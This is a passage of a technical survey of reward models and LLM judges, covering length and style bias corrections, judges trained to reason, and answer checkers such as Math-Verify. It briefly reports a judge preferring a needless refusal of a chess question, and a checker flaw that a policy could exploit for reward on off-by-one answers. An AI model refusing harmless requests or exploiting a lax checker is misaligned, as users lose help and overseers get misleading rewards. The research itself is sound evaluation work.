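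The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and 22,065 pairs of human-ranked answers. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while pairwise accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the chosen answer was the longer one, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. When it was the shorter one, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

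These figures show that much of the bias survived. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs, so the quality score must have preferred the longer answer in about

$$0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times 0.546 = 73\%$$

of them. The ordinary model did so in 78%. A score can be uncorrelated with length and still favour longer answers because the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves each prompt's constant free, so the model can satisfy the penalty by lowering every score on prompts that attract long answers, and no comparison changes. That would explain the numbers, although the experiments don't establish it.

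The method still seems to have helped in reinforcement learning. Eight college students compared policy models whose answers had similar average lengths, and preferred the ones trained with the quality score. The extra output adds almost no computation, but the reward model needs retraining, and the developer must know in advance which feature to separate.

### Correcting the finished scores

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character in the response, often 0.001 points. That rate may be far too high for one reward model and too low for another, since their scores have no common unit.

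Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve of score against length to a large batch of scored answers, then subtract it from each score. The method requires no labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. It raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points.

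The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers in the batch are better on average, the curve includes some of that quality and the correction removes it. RewardBench also favours the method because its correct maths solutions are about half as long as the incorrect ones. Reducing the model's preference for longer answers therefore raises its score there, even if it judges mathematics no better.

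On RM-Bench, the correction went too far. When Shinoda and colleagues applied it to the scoring model FsfairX, hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Using log-odds as in the two-feature example, the weight on style went from about +1.0 to −0.5, which means the model went from preferring elaborate answers to preferring plain ones, though less strongly.

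A likely reason, identified by Fein and colleagues, is that the curve pools answers to different prompts. On AlpacaEval, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K, best-of-64 accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Fein and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but their objection is sound. Best-of-N and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt, so the trend within a prompt is what matters.

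Judges that state a probability allow a different correction. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which uses labelled pairs to find groups in which the judge's confidence is systematically wrong. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of the first answer in a set of pairs where that answer is much longer, but people choose it only 65% of the time. CaLLM lowers the judge's confidence on such pairs. For a group $g$ and a band of confidence $I$, the error it tries to reduce is

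$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f \mid g,\ f \in I\,]\,\big|,$$

where $f$ is the judge's probability for the first answer and $Y$ is 1 if people preferred that answer and 0 otherwise.

CaLLM searches for patterns in the judge's errors without requiring anyone to name the groups, using the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. On five datasets, it reduced error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for a judge's preference for its own model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Naming the groups cut the length error by roughly another third.

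CaLLM needs labelled pairs similar to those it will judge, and it can miss groups that are rare or that the numerical summary doesn't capture. It also uses agreement with the labels as its standard, and the labels in these datasets mostly record preferences. If annotators preferred long wrong answers, a perfectly calibrated judge would choose them as often as the annotators did.

### Editing the network

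Fein and colleagues' projection method removes one direction from the hidden state just before the output layer. To find the direction for length, they average the hidden states of verbose right answers, subtract the average for concise right answers, and scale the difference to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}\rVert}, \qquad h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

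If the output layer multiplies the hidden state by weights $w$, the new score is

$$w\cdot h' = w\cdot h - (w\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

Here $p\cdot h$ measures how far the answer's hidden state lies in the verbose direction, and $w\cdot p$ is the rate at which the model rewarded movement in that direction. The rate is negative for a model that penalises verbosity, so the same formula corrects a bias for or against verbosity.

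The first column of results below shows how often each model preferred a verbose right solution to a wrong one of ordinary length. The second shows best-of-64 accuracy on 807 GSM8K questions, with a direction fitted to other questions. All figures are percentages before and after the edit. (The RewardBench 2 figures are mostly higher than the scores quoted earlier for the same models, so only the changes are informative.)

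| Reward model | Verbose right solution preferred | Best-of-64 | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 83.7 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 36.4 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5 → 75.9 | 65.8 → 65.7 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 71.0 → 81.4 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2 → 75.5 | 71.5 → 71.3 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 → 69.8 | 68.3 → 68.5 | 89.4 → 89.5 |

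As intended, the edit stopped the DeBERTa model from scoring long solutions higher and made the newer models penalize them much less. But average best-of-64 accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model. The average for the four newer models didn't change. Length had little influence on their scores for ordinary solutions even before the edit, so there was little to correct.

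Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers don't consider this a meaningful loss because it is within 5 points, but that margin is lenient, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The projection worked better for hedging. Hedging a right answer had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the projection cut this loss to about zero without changing the RewardBench 2 average. It also made the scores more informative, because they now favoured hedging mainly where the model was wrong. On PlausibleQA, Skywork on Llama had preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged one 99% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 87% of the time on the rest. After the projection, these figures were 74% and 23%.

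*BIASREDUCER*, by Liu and colleagues, edits the output weights instead of the hidden state. At full strength, subtracting $(w\cdot p)\,p$ from $w$ gives the same score as the formula above, but the method differs in how it chooses the directions and the strength. An encoder is trained to recognise seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and the method finds the direction in the hidden state that varies with each. It sets the strength of each edit so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs stays within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by their influence on the scores, without using labels, and combines several edits.

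Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, a larger gain than from either kind of further training. On 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred an answer that was shorter and had no more formatting than the other, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. A model that always chose the plainer answer would do extremely well on both tests, so these gains alone don't show whether the edit removed a bias or reversed it. The limit on held-out accuracy gives some protection against reversal. In reinforcement learning, Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 285 words with the edited reward model and 331 with the original.

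Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, finds individual neurons throughout the network whose activity rises or falls with one of five features, such as length, bold type or exclamation marks, and holds each of those neurons at its median value. This changes under 2% of neurons and needs no retraining, but finding good settings took 100 trials on 500 RewardBench examples. CIRM reversed FsfairX's preference on the invented "autumn hormone", but its effects on benchmarks were small. For example, FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench pairs with a shorter right answer went from 77.9% to 78.0%.

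CIRM had a larger effect when FsfairX labelled the data for training Llama 3 8B. The policy model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.7% to 51.2%, and its length-corrected win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. A simple length penalty raised the length-corrected rate much further, to 44.0%, but lowered the ordinary rate to 46.9%. The researchers see that fall as a drawback of penalising length, though it may partly reflect the benchmark judge's bias towards long answers.

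### Biases without a single direction

Projection fully removes a bias only if the network represents it entirely along the removed directions. Fein and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier on the hidden states, removing the direction it used, and training a second classifier on the result. For length in Malik and colleagues' model, the first classifier scored 0.996 and the second scored 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. In the smallest Skywork model, the second classifier scored 0.77, so other directions still carried information about length.

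The projection also worked poorly on the reward models' preferences for agreement with the user and for particular writers. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that Qwen2.5 7B assigned a higher probability than other language models did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. No single feature, such as length or bold type, defines the style of that text, so the contrasting answers needed for a projection are difficult to build.

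### Ignoring style and recognising a correct answer

The table shows RM-Bench accuracy before and after several of these corrections, in per cent. GRM is a scoring model with 2 billion parameters.

| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 |
| Subtracting the length curve | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |
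| CIRM | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| CIRM | GRM | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| Reweighted pairs, three goals | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Reweighted pairs, fifteen goals | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 |

Changes in hard accuracy ranged from −1 to +30 points, while normal accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. The corrections changed how much style affected the reward models' judgments but barely changed their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

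Accuracy on normal pairs is a rough ceiling on the accuracy that correcting for style bias can achieve on hard pairs without favouring plain answers. In maths, Wang and colleagues' original model scored 21.4% on hard pairs and 60.6% on normal ones. Removing its style bias completely would raise hard accuracy to about 60%, with about four in ten hard pairs still judged wrongly. Reweighting raised hard accuracy to 35.2% or 44.1%, depending on the target, while normal accuracy fell to between 58% and 59%.

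Liu and colleagues found similar results in maths. Average accuracy on hard pairs rose from 40.9% to 48.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was InternLM2 7B, whose accuracy barely changed, from 66.8% to 65.9%, because its maths verdicts had depended little on style.

In the problem about Ann's tank, this kind of correction could remove the fluent solution's advantage in length and layout, but the reward model would still have to detect the false step.

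## Judges that work out the answer, and automatic checkers

A judge that solves the problem about Ann's tank itself gets 60 litres. It can then reject the fluent solution because it ends in 50, even if the judge misses the false step. Developers now train generative judges to work this way. When a problem has a known answer, they can also give the judge that answer, or have a program compare it with each solution's final answer.

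### Training a judge to reason before its verdict

Reinforcement learning can improve a generative judge's analysis even if nobody supplies a good one to copy, because only the verdict needs a label:

1. The judge writes several analyses of the same preference pair, each ending in a verdict for A or B.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label and gives a reward, such as 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.
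3. GRPO makes the analyses that reached the right verdict more probable and the others less.

If six of eight analyses reach the right verdict, GRPO gives each of those six an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two −1.73. It therefore reinforces a bad argument that happened to reach the right verdict as strongly as a good one.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters this way. Some started from ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models, which first learned to imitate about 8,700 analyses by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Others started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on long written reasoning, and went straight to reinforcement learning.

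The prompt tells the judge to decide first whether a request is chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria suited to the request and applies them to both answers. For reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, it writes its own solution and then evaluates the two answers against it. The largest version built on a DeepSeek model scored 91.8% in maths and 74.1% in code on RM-Bench, where the best earlier models had reached 73% and 63%.

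A rough calculation shows where solving first helps. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right, and the judge solves the problem correctly with probability $p$. When its own answer is wrong, it matches the wrong answer on offer with probability $q$ and the judge picks that one; otherwise the judge guesses. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p + (1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.4$, the judge is right 93% of the time. On problems it never solves, it is right only 30% of the time, worse than guessing, because it picks wrong answers that match its own. A real judge can do better, since reading a correct answer may lead it to revise its own. But the formula gives a reason not to build the judge on the same model as the policy, because the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

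### J1 and training without human labels

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges on 22,000 pairs without human preference labels. For 5,000 problems from the MATH collection, the rejected solution was one that did not reach the known answer. The other 17,000 prompts came from users' conversations with chatbots. For each of these, a language model altered the user's request, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected response.

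J1 prompts the judge to think but doesn't require it to solve the problem. During training, the judges still learned to write their own reference answers and criteria, and to check each answer a second time. The table shows percentage accuracy on the MATH pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained with DPO on the same pairs as J1.

| Judge | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
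| Llama, prompted to judge | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| EvalPlanner | 59.0 | 81.7 |
| J1 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| J1, majority of 32 verdicts | 76.6 | 88.1 |

These gains are large, though J1 had trained on problems from the same collection.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried giving wrong verdicts a reward of −1, as in RM-R1, instead of 0. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.4% to 70.8%. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, the two schemes should produce identical advantages. The gap is therefore probably chance variation between training runs, and differences of 2 or 3 points between judges of this kind mean little.

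To reduce position bias, the researchers trained one 8B version that earned a reward only if it was right in both orders. Its verdict changed with the order on 28.7% of the correctness pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary version. Another version, which scored one answer at a time, was right on 53.8% of pairs, while the two-answer version was right in both orders on 43.9%.

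Whitehouse and colleagues take this as evidence for reading answers separately, but the two-answer version faced a stricter test, because a guess has to be right twice. If each tie and each change of verdict counts as half right, the two versions score 58.5% and 58.3%. As with PairJudge RM, there is little sign that seeing the solutions side by side helps.

### Whether the written reasoning is what helps

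Judges that reason in writing differ from scoring models in their base models, training data and algorithms, so a higher score doesn't prove that the writing caused it. Much of RM-R1's advantage in maths came from its base model. *RM-OPD* tested two 7-billion-parameter models on RM-Bench's maths pairs before and after RM-R1's training. An ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model went from 60.0% to 63.3%. DeepSeek's reasoning model went from 82.5% to 84.1%. Merely prompting the reasoning model to judge gave a far better result than training the chat model for the job. (The tests may not have used RM-R1's own prompt, which would understate its gains.)

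This comparison can't separate the effect of writing an analysis from the model's ability either, because DeepSeek built its 7B model on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Chen and colleagues ran a more closely matched test with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. They trained one copy on about 9,000 written analyses and another to output only the verdict for the same pairs. The copy that wrote analyses scored 76.3% on RM-Bench and 72.0% on RMB, another general benchmark. The verdict-only copy scored 74.8% and 66.9%. With the full data and reinforcement learning, the lead on RM-Bench grew to 3.7 points, but the two models' training algorithms also differed.

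They also trained a 14B reasoning model with limits of 512 to 8,192 tokens per analysis, and accuracy rose with the limit. This is better evidence that writing the analysis itself improves accuracy, because the base model and the data stayed the same.

A judge can also write at length without solving the problem. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for a request, critiques the answers by those principles and scores them. It can also repeat this process and vote on the results. In the figures that Whitehouse and colleagues collected for the same MATH pairs, DeepSeek-GRM scored 68.8%, or 70.0% with 32 samples and a second model to weigh them. A 27B scoring model from the same work, which was trained on the same number of pairs and writes no reasoning, scored 73.2%. In mathematics, written reasoning seems to help mainly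 when it contains a solution, which would fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over scoring models in the maths part of RewardBench 2.

### Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

Chen and colleagues illustrate RM-R1 with two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A version trained without the imitation stage chose answer A for its clear list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose B, marking A down for symptoms it classed as untypical, such as vision loss. Accuracy was the right thing to check, but damage to the retina is a well-known complication of the disease. Because the verdict matched the label, a reward based on the verdict gives this analysis full marks despite the error.

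*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that, for several judges, at least a quarter of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in more detail in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using pairs of responses for which human annotators had explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Nineteen language models each gave a verdict and five reasons for it, and another model matched those reasons one to one with the annotators' points.

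The best judges recovered only about 40% of the points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's share of the points was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models rightly preferred answer B. o3 found that A broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for a heading that said the advertisements were under 100 characters. It would presumably have given the same credit if the heading had been false. A low share doesn't always prove bad judgement, because a judge can have a good reason that no annotator wrote down.

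Two papers from November 2026 examine what rewarding only the verdict does to a judge's reasons. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and decoration count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both answers, then gives its verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) also has the judge write criteria, but focuses on whether the judge applies each one correctly.

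Both groups started with a judge trained by imitation, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 pairs, in per cent.

| Training | RightDiff: verdict right | RightDiff: right on wrong grounds | Explicit criteria: verdict right | Explicit criteria: single criteria judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.5 | 10.8 | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.1 | 22.5 | 74.9 | 54.3 |
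| Reward for verdict and reasons | 77.7 | 4.6 | 76.7 | 65.8 |

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict made its verdicts slightly better but its reasons worse. A judge that has already settled on response A can mark A as the winner on every criterion, and the reward will never correct those marks.

To prevent this, RightDiff multiplies two rewards,

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}},$$

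where the first is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the share of points in a reference analysis that the judge's reasons match. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the commentary. Each reason can match only one point, and only as many reasons count as there are reference points. Without that limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair on average instead of 3.3.

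The second group uses a separate small model as a probe. The probe receives the two answers and one criterion, but not the judge's verdict, and picks the better answer on that criterion alone. The judge gets a reward for agreeing with the probe.

The two results are not independent, because the papers share a first author and the same pool of training data. Language models also wrote the reference analyses for training and structured those used in the tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning what such models tend to mention. After verdict-only training, the RightDiff judge listed 2.5 differences instead of 3.2, which left fewer chances to match a point. But Wang and colleagues, a different team, also found that reasons got worse under verdict-only training. Their combined reward raised the share of recovered points from 25% to 37% and accuracy on JudgeBench by 7 percentage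 points.

Rewarding good reasons requires a way to recognise them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested two methods on 49 examples that researchers had checked by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged directly whether a critique was sound, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward from this comparison for pairs that have only a label.

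A judge can give better reasons without being better at mathematics. On RM-Bench's maths pairs, RightDiff's 8B judge scored 75.9% and the judge with the probe scored 73.4%. JudgeLRM, an earlier judge built on the same base model, Qwen3 8B, scored 86.4% but did much worse in chat. In the tank problem, a RightDiff judge could identify the final answers, 60 and 50, as the difference that matters without working out which is right.

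### A teacher that works the problem first

*RM-OPD*, from October 2026, addresses both the reasoning and the mathematics. Its researchers first trained three separate judges, for maths, code and safety, by rewarding their verdicts. These became teachers for a single student judge. The student writes an analysis of a pair, and the teacher for that subject rates every word of it:

$$a_t = \log q(j_t \mid \text{pair},\ \text{criteria},\ j_{<t}) - \log p(j_t \mid \text{pair},\ j_{<t}).$$

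Here $j_t$ is the next word of the student's analysis, $j_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that word. Training makes the word more probable if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. A false step can therefore lower the probability of particular words, whereas a reward for the verdict applies equally to every word of the analysis.

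Only the teacher receives the criteria. For maths, they require it to solve the problem before comparing the two solutions, to check signs, units and other constraints, and to prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one. They also include a warning that two solutions with the same answer may share a mistake. The student has to learn these habits from the teacher's probabilities.

These are accuracies on RM-Bench's maths pairs, in per cent:

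| Judge | Built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Built on DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to judge | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Trained on all three subjects by verdict | 62.7 | 87.9 |
| Maths teacher | 65.2 | 90.3 |
| RM-OPD student | 64.8 | 91.3 |

The student model roughly matches its maths teacher and also handles code and safety. The base model again matters more than the training method, since no method brought the chat model close to the reasoning model without that training.

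The criteria themselves added 1.7 points on average across 12 sets of pairs and made the analyses about a quarter longer. The gain was smallest in maths, probably because a reasoning model works the problem without being told to. The researchers acknowledge a more basic limit, that a student model learns to repeat its teacher's confident errors.

### Giving the judge the answer

When the right answer is known, the judge only has to decide whether a given answer agrees with it, not solve the problem. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong answer. At least two people checked every label. The judge saw one answer at a time and judged it right or wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

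| Judge | With reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

A model with 4 billion parameters that was given the reference did much better than one with 235 billion that was not. Scoring models, which were given no reference and only had to rank the right answer above the wrong one, did even worse. Qwen2.5-Math-RM 72B scored 78.0% and Skywork-Reward 8B scored 63.5%.

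The remaining errors often came from answers that look different but mean the same thing. Judges rejected a correct list of values because it was in another order, or a correct formula because it was not simplified.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge scored 72.6%, while a program that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, because 709 of them are wrong. Since the answers were chosen for disagreement, the scores are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, but they show that judges can still make mistakes when they have a reference answer.

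A better judge of this kind also selects better training data. Yan and colleagues had a policy model write 64 solutions to each problem in two maths training sets, then trained models on the solutions that a judge accepted. The trained models did consistently better on three maths tests when the judge was Qwen3 4B than when it was Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored only 73% on VerifyBench.

### Programs that compare final answers

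A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a solution, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference. It needs no language model, and confident wording doesn't affect its result, but it handles differences in notation poorly. On VerifyBench, the widely used program Math-Verify was right on 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of expressions, but on only 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of answers in words. Rejecting every answer would score 50%, so the two lowest figures probably include many cases in which the program returned no usable verdict.

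Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, examined such failures in September 2026. The audit started from 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that preserve the meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. If a checker rejects such a rewrite, the checker is wrong by construction, and nobody has to adjudicate. These are the results for four checkers:

| Checker | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of all rewrites | Accepted, of those judged |
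|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The second checker tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then the algebra program SymPy. It never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct answers. If a training program treats a missing verdict as a failure, the policy model gets no reward for those answers either.

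In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of Math-Verify's rejections. Errors like these may do limited harm in training, because a policy model can learn to leave out punctuation such as a full stop.

Accepting wrong answers is worse, and here the second checker has a flaw that its perfect record on correct answers conceals. Its numerical comparison accepts an answer $a$ in place of the reference $g$ if

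$$|a-g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|.$$

This checker accepts an answer that is off by one once $|g|$ reaches 10,000. In Xin's tests, it rejected every off-by-one answer below that size and accepted every one from there up, 206 in all. The other three checkers rejected them all. For example, eight books can stand on a shelf in 40,320 different orders, and this checker would also accept 40,319. Counting problems often have large whole-number answers, and miscounting by one is a natural mistake. Requiring an exact match for whole numbers would fix the problem.

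Xin did no training, so the effect on a policy model is unknown. But the checker's error is systematic, so a policy model would get full reward every time it made such a mistake. The checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall, but that figure does not show the threshold.

### Formal proof

Proofs have no final answer to compare. Yan and colleagues left them out of VerifyBench because checking proofs requires specialised methods, and they suggest using formal languages such as Lean. Checking a proof formally removes the need to trust a judge's impression of the argument.

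The translation from ordinary language can still be wrong. If someone misreads the tank problem as draining a third and then a quarter of the original 120 litres, Lean will accept a proof that 50 litres remain, because $120 - 40 - 30 = 50$ is true, even though this valid proof answers a different question. Formal test sets can also have faults, and Xin cites a 2026 audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings.

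### Tasks with no checker

An automatic checker needs a reference answer, a runnable test or a formal statement. Developers have these for many training problems, but a user who asks a new maths question usually supplies none. Best-of-N selection then has to rely on a judge that solves the problem, or on the most common answer among the N responses.

Other tasks have many different good answers, so no reference could settle whether a response is good. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives role-play and tasks that need social intelligence as examples. Creative writing, advice, summaries, explanations, and proofs in ordinary language that no one has formalised have the same difficulty. Unit tests can check whether a program gives the right output, but not whether another programmer will find it readable.

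Deciding when to refuse a request also takes judgement. In one of *RM-OPD*'s examples, a user asks how to destroy an opponent at chess. One answer refuses and talks about sportsmanship, and the other gives brief advice on controlling the centre and attacking. The judge trained by verdict on all three subjects preferred the refusal because it treated the question as hostile. The RM-OPD student correctly treated it as a question about chess strategy.
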